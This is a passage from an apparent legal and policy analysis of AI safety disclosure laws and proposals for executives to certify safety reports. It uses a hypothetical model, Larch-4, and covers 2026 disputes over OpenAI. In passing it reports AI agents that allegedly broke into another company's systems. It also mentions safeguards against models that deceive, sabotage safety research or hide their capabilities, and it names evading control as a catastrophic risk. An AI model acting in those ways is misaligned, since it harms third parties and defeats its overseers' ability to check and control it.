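Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bans could therefore cover a false wet-lab result for Larch-4, but would not usually cover a false claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers.

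The bans on false statements cover blog posts, interviews and testimony as well as official documents. SB 53 does not define "materially". Investors, customers, officials and the general public all read safety reports, so a court would have to decide whose view determines what is material.

*California § 22757.15* (California Legislature, 2025) allows only the attorney general to sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. The maximum is less than 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but does not face it.

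The redaction rule lets a developer remove information to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must normally explain what it removed, so a reader who sees that it withheld a wet-lab score can ask about it. A reader of a generic sentence may not know that the score exists, which gives a developer that wants to avoid questions a reason not to mention the test.

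### The good-faith exception

The bans exempt a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeats a test result that nobody has checked is acting in good faith, but a court might find the statement unreasonable. The rule is therefore stricter than the 1995 safe harbor, under which a plaintiff must prove that the speaker actually knew a forecast was false.

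Legislators added the exception late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, six days after the latest amendments, lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

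Three business groups still objected that a developer could pay $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047.

The lower cap reduced the penalty a developer could face for lying, but both changes also made it less risky for an honest developer to be specific. In the illustrative model, the specific sentence still has a 1% chance of proving false after $15,000 of checks. If the developer can show that it acted honestly and reasonably in nine out of ten of these errors, its chance of a penalty falls to 0.1%. If the exception also protects nine out of ten false but vague sentences, the chance of a penalty for a vague sentence falls from 0.2% to 0.02%.

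| Maximum penalty | Good-faith exception | Extra cost of being specific, including checks | qV must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | No | $95,000 | $85,000 |
| $10 million | Yes | $23,000 | $13,000 |
| $1 million | No | $23,000 | $13,000 |
| $1 million | Yes | $15,800 | $5,800 |

With these numbers, the exception helps a careful developer exactly as much as a tenfold cut in the penalty would, without lowering the penalty for deliberate lies. Legislators could have added the exception and kept the $10 million cap. The exception also encourages developers to check their numbers, because a developer that publishes an unchecked number will struggle to show that the number was reasonable.

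### The penalty for breaking one's own framework

A large developer can also face a penalty of up to $1 million if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse an honest failure to keep a commitment.

If Larch-4's developer promises in its framework to repeat the wet-lab test every three months after release, and faulty equipment delays one test by a week, the developer has broken its framework. The same delay would not have broken a promise to repeat the test "periodically".

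If the precise promise has a 5% chance of leading to a $1 million penalty and the vague one a 0.2% chance, precision adds $48,000 to the developer's expected penalties. That is the same as in the original model, which had no checks or exception. The difference may be much smaller in practice, because the attorney general probably wouldn't sue over one late test and the penalty for a minor breach should be small. But a lawyer drafting the framework would still have good reason to prefer "periodically".

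The law thus treats specific facts more leniently than specific promises, and the thresholds in a framework are promises. A developer that expects its next model to score above a 40% threshold can also raise the threshold to 50%, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law does not expressly require the developer to publish the change before acting on it. Zhu found that most revisions to these frameworks weakened or removed commitments, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

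Against this, the law lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must describe:

1. how it uses national, international and industry standards
2. thresholds for dangerous capabilities
3. measures to reduce the risks it finds
4. reviews before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. the use of outside assessors
6. updates to the framework
7. protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft or tampering
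8. responses to serious safety incidents
9. internal governance to make sure staff follow the framework
10. risks from the developer's own use of its models

A developer cannot lawfully omit any of these subjects, whereas a British company may leave subjects out of its modern slavery statement under the 2015 Act. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, and according to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could write that it sets thresholds after consulting experts, without stating any threshold.

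The attorney general could argue that such a framework does not comply with the law. Failing to publish a compliant document carries the same $1 million maximum penalty, so SB 53 creates a penalty for vagueness, V. In the last row of the table, the developer prefers to publish the specific result if the chance of incurring V exceeds 0.58%, or about one in 170. For the promise to repeat the test, with the same $10,000 benefit, the threshold is 3.8%, or about one in 26.

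The transparency report has a similar gap. For each new model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. "Larch-4 stayed below our threshold" arguably summarises a result, even though it omits the score and the threshold. The committee noted that existing reports of this kind vary widely in detail, which can make some models look safer than others when they are not.

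Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that without it developers might cut back their safety disclosures to compete. On that view, the law is useful even if it only prevents reports from getting worse. A law that did only this would protect the more open developers from rivals that disclose less, but it would give those rivals little reason to match them.

### New York, Illinois, Connecticut and the EU

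New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). Under that version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents the law required. The word "omissions" could have covered a missing test result even if leaving it out did not make another sentence misleading.

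The same version required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to show officials an almost unredacted copy of their safety protocol on request. An investigator could have used the test records, which developers did not have to publish, to check what they published.

Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes aligned the act with California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses California's false-statement clause and exception almost word for word and drops the rules on test records and access to the protocol.

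It does improve on California's wording in one respect, by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten subjects. The Department of Financial Services could also use its rulemaking power to require, for example, that a description of a threshold include the number.

Illinois followed on 7 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the false-statement clause and its exception, and requires the kind of audit that California dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and the audit report must describe any material departure from the law's disclosure rules and include the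 lead auditor's signature certifying the results. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An auditor who compares a safety report with the test logs is more likely to find a false number than an attorney general who has only the report. That alone would give a dishonest developer another reason to be vague. But the auditor must also check whether the developer has published what the law requires, and could criticise a framework that lacks thresholds or a summary that lacks results. Illinois may therefore do more than California to penalise vagueness, depending on how strictly auditors read the requirements.

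Connecticut's SB 5 has no false-statement clause for frontier developers. Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* notes that, unlike California's law, it does not require safety plans, model evaluations or public transparency reports. It only protects employees who raise concerns.

The European Commission can fine a developer for giving it misleading answers only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. For a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the 3% maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

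| Law | State of mind | Exception | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None specified | Good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Knowledge | None | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | None specified | Good faith and reasonable | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
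| Illinois SB 315 | None specified | Good faith and reasonable | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
| Connecticut SB 5 | No false-statement clause | Not applicable | $1,000 for breaching employee protections | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Intent or negligence | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The larger penalties in New York and Illinois are for repeated violations. New York's amendments cut the maximum penalty by 90%, but they also removed the need to prove that a false statement was made knowingly, so the attorney general can now act against careless statements as well as lies.

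### One false sentence under each law

Suppose Larch-5 scores 47% on the wet-lab test, and its developer releases it with a report containing this sentence:

> Larch-5 solved 37% of the problems in our wet-lab troubleshooting test, below the 40% at which we would postpone release.

The sentence is false and clearly important, but the legal result depends on how the error happened. The table assumes that the developer is large, that each law is fully in force and, for the EU, that the developer gave the same sentence to the Commission in response to a request.

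| Law | The developer knew the score was 47% | Someone mistyped the score and nobody checked | Staff checked carefully, but the grading software had a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Penalty | Penalty if the lack of checks was unreasonable | No penalty |
| New York, as signed | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| New York, as amended, and Illinois | Penalty | Penalty if the lack of checks was unreasonable | No penalty |
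| Connecticut | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| EU | Fine | Fine if the developer was negligent | No fine |

These results cover only the false statement. If the developer promised in its framework to postpone the release of any model that scored above 40%, it also broke that promise by releasing Larch-5. California, New York (under its amended act) and Illinois could each penalise that breach separately, even if a hidden software fault caused it.

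Suppose the developer had instead written that it "tests its models and postpones release where appropriate". If it knew that Larch-5 had exceeded the threshold, that sentence might violate the false-statement clauses, which all cover misleading statements as well as false ones. But the attorney general would have to show what "appropriate" implied, and the developer could answer that it had weighed the result and decided to proceed.

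### How a false statement comes to light

California has no routine way to discover that the score was actually 47%. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Outsiders have accused OpenAI of breaching the law, but they can usually compare only what a company has published or done in public. An employee who has seen the test logs can also check the published score against them.

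SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, including a false statement. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem, but not to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

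The late amendments removed contractors from these protections. Developers often pay outside specialists to attack their models or check their tests, and SB 53 does not protect these specialists if they discover that a published result is false. It also would not protect a press officer who learned the true score, although California's general employment law protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government.

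The Illinois General Assembly adopted similar protections and required large developers to pass internal reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly. The New York State Senate's original bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had a section on employees' rights, but neither the version Hochul signed nor the amended act includes one.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) also requires large developers to share internal reports of catastrophic risk every quarter with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. Pao and colleagues point out that shareholders could use these reports to argue that a company knew its public statements about risk were false. In the Cruise case, it helped Mary Barra that nothing indicated she knew the facts contradicting "Level 4". An executive who receives a written warning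 every quarter would find it harder to argue that they didn't know.

Whistleblower protections work best when the published text is specific. An engineer who remembers a score of 47% can see that a published score of 37% is wrong, but may not be able to tell whether the company's safeguards were "appropriate". This gives a developer that intends to mislead another reason to avoid numbers, though an honest developer has little to fear if an employee finds a reasonable mistake.

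### Whether the clause discourages discussion of catastrophic risk

Critics of SB 53's false-statement clause worry that it will make developers say less about catastrophic risk. An executive who discusses the subject in an interview might say something that the attorney general later considers misleading. Saying nothing avoids that danger, and the company may already prefer silence because the subject alarms customers and invites regulation.

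Supporters reply that developers cannot stay silent altogether, because SB 53 requires them to publish frameworks and summaries of their tests. If they have to discuss catastrophic risk in reasonable detail, a penalty for bad-faith falsehoods should make what they publish more reliable. This argument holds for the required documents only to the extent that the law demands detail. It does not apply to podcasts and blog posts, where a developer can still say nothing.

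The good-faith exception reduces the problem there too. It should protect an executive who sincerely gives a reasoned estimate that advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if colleagues think the figure is 1% or 50%. Cautious lawyers may still advise against giving the estimate, because the company would have to defend it in court before the exception helped. The clause also applies to an executive who falsely reassures the public, so the public is better off without some of the statements it discourages.

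New York's original wording would have avoided most of this difficulty by covering only statements in or about required documents. But an executive could then have told an interviewer something false about a model's dangers without breaching the act, as long as the remark did not concern one of those documents.

It is too early to tell who is right. A fair test would compare how often and how specifically developers discussed catastrophic risk in voluntary statements before and after January 2026. Even then, the law's effect would be hard to separate from that of more capable models, which give developers more to discuss.

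### xAI's challenge to a related disclosure law

The supporters' reply works only if the duty to publish survives in court. In *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI has challenged another California disclosure law, AB 2013. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, including its sources, when they collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argues that this violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

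On 4 March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Pao and colleagues report that the judge reasoned that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. The ruling does not settle the constitutional question, and xAI has appealed.

California could make a similar argument for SB 53, since a business choosing a model might want to know how it performed in safety tests. A test score is also a fact, like the source of a dataset. A developer's view of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion on a controversial subject, which the government has less freedom to compel. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. A rule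 requiring test results might therefore be easier to defend than one requiring a general account of the risks.

The false-statement clause also raises a First Amendment question. States can usually ban misleading claims made to sell a product, but the First Amendment protects some false statements. In 2012 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a federal law against lying about military medals. An executive's remarks in a public debate about AI would probably receive more protection than a test result in a safety report.

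If a court struck down SB 53's publication duties but left its false-statement clause in force, Larch-5's developer could lawfully publish nothing about the wet-lab test but would still face a penalty for publishing a false score. The critics' concern about silence would then be much more serious.

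## Proposals to make AI executives certify safety claims

California's SB 53 penalises a company for making a false statement but does not require an executive to sign its safety report. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a signature. Under the versions considered for most of its time in the legislature, an executive who signed dishonestly could also have been imprisoned.

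### SB 1047 and the threat of perjury

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered developers of the largest AI models and would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee them. The April version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required each developer to send the division "an annual certification under penalty of perjury of compliance with these provisions". The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it.

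Unlike a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, this one had no fixed wording. The officer had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, the developer's test results, and the risk that the developer's precautions would be insufficient. An officer of Larch-4's developer would therefore have had to report the result of the wet-lab test, but only to the state.

A developer could have avoided most of the bill's duties if it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a model before training it. The developer would also have had to certify this under penalty of perjury, so an officer would have sworn to a prediction about a model that did not yet exist. The bill would have protected developers that wrongly certified a model in good faith and promptly reported the error. A California Assembly committee later proposed dropping the pre-training exemption and adding outside audits from 2028.

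The technology industry attacked the perjury clause. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned that it would drive developers out of the state, and noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison. The group imagined investigators pursuing a developer because a criminal had used its model to write a phishing email. Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* quotes a more extreme claim, that the state could jail people for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

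Wiener and other supporters replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. The phishing email would not have made the officer guilty of perjury unless he or she had knowingly certified something false.

That answers Y Combinator's objection, but a careful officer still had some reason to worry. California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one the person knows to be false. An officer who sincerely believed the certificate would have had a defence, but one who signed without any idea whether it was true might not. The bill also required developers to have "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, so an officer who certified compliance was vouching for that judgement as well as for facts such as test scores.

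### What replaced the perjury clause

In August 2024, Wiener announced amendments that removed the bill's criminal penalties. He said that opponents had misrepresented the perjury clause and that civil penalties were enough to deter people from lying to the government. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) attributed the changes to input from the technology community.

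The version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August still required the same senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance and send it to the attorney general. The developer now had to take "reasonable care", which is easier to vouch for than reasonable assurance.

SB 1047 would also have required the officer to describe how he or she had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed and the tests that supported the statement. This would have improved on Sarbanes-Oxley, under which an executive who signs the certificate without reading the report is hard to catch. Under SB 1047, that executive would have had to falsely claim to have reviewed specific documents, and the attorney general could have asked colleagues whether the executive had ever seen them.

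The penalty was much weaker, however. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and more for a repeat violation, but generally only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If someone discovered a false statement before anything went wrong, the state would mostly have been limited to seeking a court order.

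In a letter of 23 August, a coalition including CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, acknowledged the concession on perjury but said the bill still exposed developers to "untenable liability risks". In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, so the veto is weak evidence of whether he would have accepted a signed statement. Wiener's follow-up bill a year later, SB 53, did not require such a statement.

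### The federal bills of 2026

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would require developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, but would not require executives to certify them. A large developer would have to register with the Commerce Department and name three contacts, the first of whom would answer inquiries but would not vouch for anything.

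The bill would instead require certifications from outsiders. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit, and the lead auditor would certify the results. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. That organisation's lead partner would certify at least every six months that its assessment "is accurate and does not omit any material information".

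| Document | Who signs | What must not be false | State of mind | Penalty under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's transparency report | Nobody | Statements, or the impression they give, on the required subjects | Knowledge, with a good-faith exception | Up to $1 million a day for the developer |
| Annual audit | Lead auditor | The results of the audit | None specified | None specified for the auditor |
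| Six-monthly assessment | Lead partner of the verification organisation | The assessment, including by material omission | Knowledge | Loss of the organisation's licence |
| Developer's response to the assessment | Nobody | The response, including by material omission | None specified | Up to $1 million a day for the developer |

The partner's certificate is broader than the one chief executives sign under section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, because it covers material omissions even if they do not make another statement misleading. If the organisation knew that Larch-4's developer had run a second wet-lab test with a worse result, its partner could not honestly leave that test out. The penalty would fall on the organisation, not the partner. The organisation would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

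The developer would have to send the Commerce Department a response within 30 days of each assessment, and the bill's strictest rule for the developer itself applies to this response. A careless omission would be enough for a penalty, with no good-faith exception. The response would summarize the assessment's main findings, and the department could compare that summary with the original assessment. The public would get a separate summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

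The July bill was more lenient than California's law about the transparency report. Larch-5's developer would pay no penalty for a mistyped score, because it would not have made the false statement knowingly. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill was meant to displace closely related state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois. It could therefore have removed those laws' penalties for careless false statements.

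Under the bill, individuals who wilfully violate an emergency order to restrict a model could face up to ten years in prison. An executive who lied in a transparency report would not face that penalty.

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Two more proposals followed in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that none would override stronger state laws. They do not describe certification by a developer's executive in any of the three.

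Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. This might produce more specific disclosures than an executive's signature would. Like SEC staff reviewing a share offering, the regulator could keep asking for details, in this case the score and the threshold, and each week of delay could cost the developer far more than a $1 million fine. Approval would not by itself put the score in a public report.

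Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the SAFE AI Act draft on 2 December. Two weeks earlier, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs had published an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The government would then know the wet-lab result without relying on an executive's word, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

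Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a system of independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay as long as the payment did not depend on their findings. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department. In this account, too, the duty to report falls on the evaluators, and the article does not mention certification by executives. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

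Legislators have some reason to prefer outside signers, because an auditor can compare the report with the logs and has less to gain from a flattering result. But an auditor does not decide what the developer publishes or when it releases a model. If the head of testing privately told the chief executive that the wet-lab test was too short, an auditor might never hear about it, whereas a certificate from the chief executive could cover that conversation.

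### New York's choice between certifying and confessing

New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also oversee AI developers under the RAISE Act, has more experience with such certificates than most regulators. Since 2018 it has made banks, insurers and other companies it licenses certify their compliance with its cybersecurity rule. Under amendments from 2023, the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign one of two documents by 15 April each year:

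- a certificate that the company materially complied with the rule in the previous calendar year, based on records that are sufficient to demonstrate it
- an acknowledgment that it did not, which identifies each section it failed to comply with, describes the nature and extent of the failure, and gives a timetable for fixing it or confirms that the company has already done so.

The second document resembles the SEC's order of June 2002, which let executives explain under oath why they could not vouch for their accounts. It is also more specific than the first, because a company that complied can sign a standard form, while one that did not must explain, for example, which systems its staff could still log in to with only a password.

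The rule has no fixed penalty for a false certificate, so the department relies on its general powers. In 2021 the brokerage National Securities paid $3 million after certifying that it had complied in 2019, although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication. In 2022 the vision insurer EyeMed paid $4.5 million after the department found that the company had not carried out an adequate risk assessment and had filed improper certificates four years in a row.

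Both companies had also broken other parts of the rule, so nobody can tell how much of each penalty was for the certificate. The companies paid the penalties, rather than the people who had signed the certificates. The department was investigating cyberattacks in both cases, and it might not have noticed a company with equally poor security that had not been attacked.

There is little evidence on whether the option to admit failures has made companies more candid. The department treats the filings as confidential, so outsiders cannot count the acknowledgments or compare them with what examiners find. A company that admits a failure is certain to attract examiners' attention, but one that files a false certificate faces consequences only if somebody discovers it. This would be a bigger problem with an AI developer that no examiner visits than it is with banks, which examiners visit anyway.

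### Mark Zuckerberg's certificates

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has required one named executive, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to certify his company's compliance with a privacy order. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over its handling of users' data, including the data that Cambridge Analytica had obtained. The accompanying 20-year order requires Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers to certify every quarter that its privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. The FTC warned that a false certificate could expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties.

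Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it shielded Zuckerberg and other executives from liability for past conduct and did little to change a business built on collecting data. The second objection also applies to the certificate, because Zuckerberg can truthfully certify that the company has the required procedures while it continues to collect as much data as they allow.

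In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the order. The FTC relied partly on an independent assessor, who had found serious gaps in the privacy programme. Meta disputed the accusations. The FTC proposed tighter restrictions on the company but did not charge Zuckerberg over his certificates.

Zuckerberg may well have signed in good faith, relying on what his staff told him. But the order's outside assessor gave the FTC more specific information about the privacy programme's weaknesses than the certificates evidently had. The certificates may still have improved the programme in ways outsiders cannot see, because they gave him a personal reason to ask about it every three months.

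### A sample certificate for a safety report

It is much harder for an executive to check whether an AI model is safe than whether a company uses multi-factor authentication. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed, argues that evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and outside audits all depend on methods that do not yet exist. Requiring an officer to certify that a model is safe would therefore invite either a refusal or a statement too heavily qualified to mean anything.

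The officer could vouch for the developer's records instead. The certificate below is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it.

> I am the chief executive of the company that developed Larch-4. I have read the attached safety report and questioned the head of testing about it. I certify that:
>
> 1. The report lists every scored run of the wet-lab troubleshooting test on Larch-4 before its release, including runs that we repeated or abandoned.
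> 2. Each score in the report matches the test logs. The head of testing has confirmed this to me in writing.
> 3. The report gives the score at which we would have postponed release, the date we chose that score, and any later change to it.
> 4. The report describes every written objection to our conclusions from staff or outside testers.
> 5. The report describes every limitation of the test that I know of. I do not certify that a different test would give the same result.
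> 6. I cannot certify the following points, for the reasons given: [list, or "none"].

The opening sentences borrow from the final version of SB 1047 by requiring the officer to state what he or she did before signing. The last clause borrows from New York. The rest follows Zickfeld and colleagues' finding that the most effective oath named exactly what people might lie about.

### What the officer could truthfully sign

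Suppose the wet-lab test had 50 problems and Larch-4 solved 13 of them, or 26%. If the problems are a random sample of the tasks the developer cares about, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 16% to just under 40%, which only narrowly excludes the threshold. The interval also depends on the developer having used the model as skilfully as a determined attacker would. With better prompts or more attempts at each problem, Larch-4 might have solved 22 problems.

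| Statement | Could the officer sign it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Larch-4 is safe | No | No available test can establish this |
| Larch-4 cannot help anyone make a biological weapon | No | The test covers a small part of the work, and a skilled user might get more from the model |
| Larch-4's true success rate is below 40% | Only with qualifications | The sample is small and the method may underestimate the model |
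| Larch-4 solved 13 of the 50 problems on 3 March | Yes, after checking | The logs show it, unless the grading was wrong |
| The report lists every scored run | Yes, if the company logs every run | Staff can compare the report with the logs |

An honest officer can sign the last two statements today, however immature the science is. Readers would not learn from them whether Larch-4 is dangerous, but outside experts would have the numbers they need to form their own view. The second clause of the certificate would remain true even if a hidden fault in the grading software had produced the wrong score, because the officer certifies only that the report matches the logs. This protects honest officers, but someone else has to check the quality of the test.

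The first clause matters most for specificity, because it makes omitting a result a false statement. In the illustrative model, a developer that spends $15,000 on checks and publishes the score still has a 1% chance of error. With a $1 million penalty, that error risk costs it an expected $10,000, which the $10,000 benefit from being specific offsets, so publishing has a net cost of $15,000. If the developer omits the score and its chief executive signs anyway, its expected penalty is $1 million multiplied by the chance of being caught. Publishing is therefore cheaper if that chance is above 1.5%.

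An auditor with access to the logs might raise the chance to 20% and the expected cost of the omission to $200,000. With a $10 million penalty, the expected cost would be $105,000 for publishing and $2 million for the omission. With the certificate in place, a higher penalty therefore strengthens the incentive to publish the specific report.

The certificate would also create new ways to avoid disclosure. A developer could run fewer tests, or call an early run a rehearsal and not score it. A regulator could limit this by specifying a minimum set of tests and requiring the company's software to log every run automatically. These rules might be practical for a wet-lab quiz, but less so for open-ended work in which outside specialists spend weeks looking for dangerous behaviour.

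The fourth clause is the riskiest. If the company has to publish every written objection, managers may encourage staff to raise their doubts by telephone, which is what critics of the SolarWinds lawsuit feared. Sending the objections only to the regulator would make this less likely. The public report could then give the number of objections and the subject of each, and the regulator could ask the objectors whether the report described their concerns fairly.

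## The 2026 lawsuits over OpenAI's safety statements

A state can sue an executive who has never signed a certificate. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over how they had marketed ChatGPT. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about how safely it tested its AI agents, which had broken into another company's systems. Earlier in the year, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety framework.

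### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier AI framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models in that category, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

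OpenAI replied that the model did not need the safeguards. In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that they apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI broke its promise because a high cybersecurity rating is enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI read the framework as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which the company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous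 work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

California's attorney general could seek a penalty if OpenAI violated its framework. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published two fairly specific facts, the model's risk category and what the framework required for it. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate safeguards for riskier models", the group would have had little to compare. But the framework was also vague enough to make a violation hard to prove. The attorney general would have to show either that OpenAI had misread its own document or that the model had an ability nobody can reliably measure. An ambiguous promise gives a developer much the same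 protection as an exemption for honest failures to follow a framework, which SB 53 does not provide.

A developer could avoid this dispute by defining the condition in its framework. For example, Larch-4's developer might write that a model has long-range autonomy if it completes at least half of a fixed set of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. This would make it harder for the developer to deny that a model had met the condition, so its lawyers would have good reason to resist the definition.

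### Florida's claims against Sam Altman

Florida filed its suit on 1 June in Highlands County against Altman and five OpenAI entities. The suit makes ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The main consumer protection claim is under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

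The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and chose which features to put into production. It accuses him of having "actively and personally participated in creating, directing, delivering, or approving" deceptive conduct. Its most specific allegation, quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, is that OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model for only a week and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

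Florida courts can hold an individual liable under the act for deceptive practices he took a direct part in. To win a penalty, the state must prove a wilful violation, but a violation is wilful under the act if the person should have known that the conduct was deceptive, which is easier to prove than scienter in a securities case. Mary Barra's ignorance protected her in the Cruise case, but Altman would not have that protection if Florida proved that safety staff had asked him for more time and he had refused.

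A certificate would give Florida some of this evidence in advance. If Altman had certified that he had questioned the head of testing and read every written objection, the state would not need to reconstruct those conversations from emails and testimony. But Florida would still have to prove that OpenAI's public statements were deceptive.

Most of the statements that Florida quotes are general:

- OpenAI says that safety is "core to our mission". A court would probably treat this as puffery.
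- Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". This is a boast with no obvious test.
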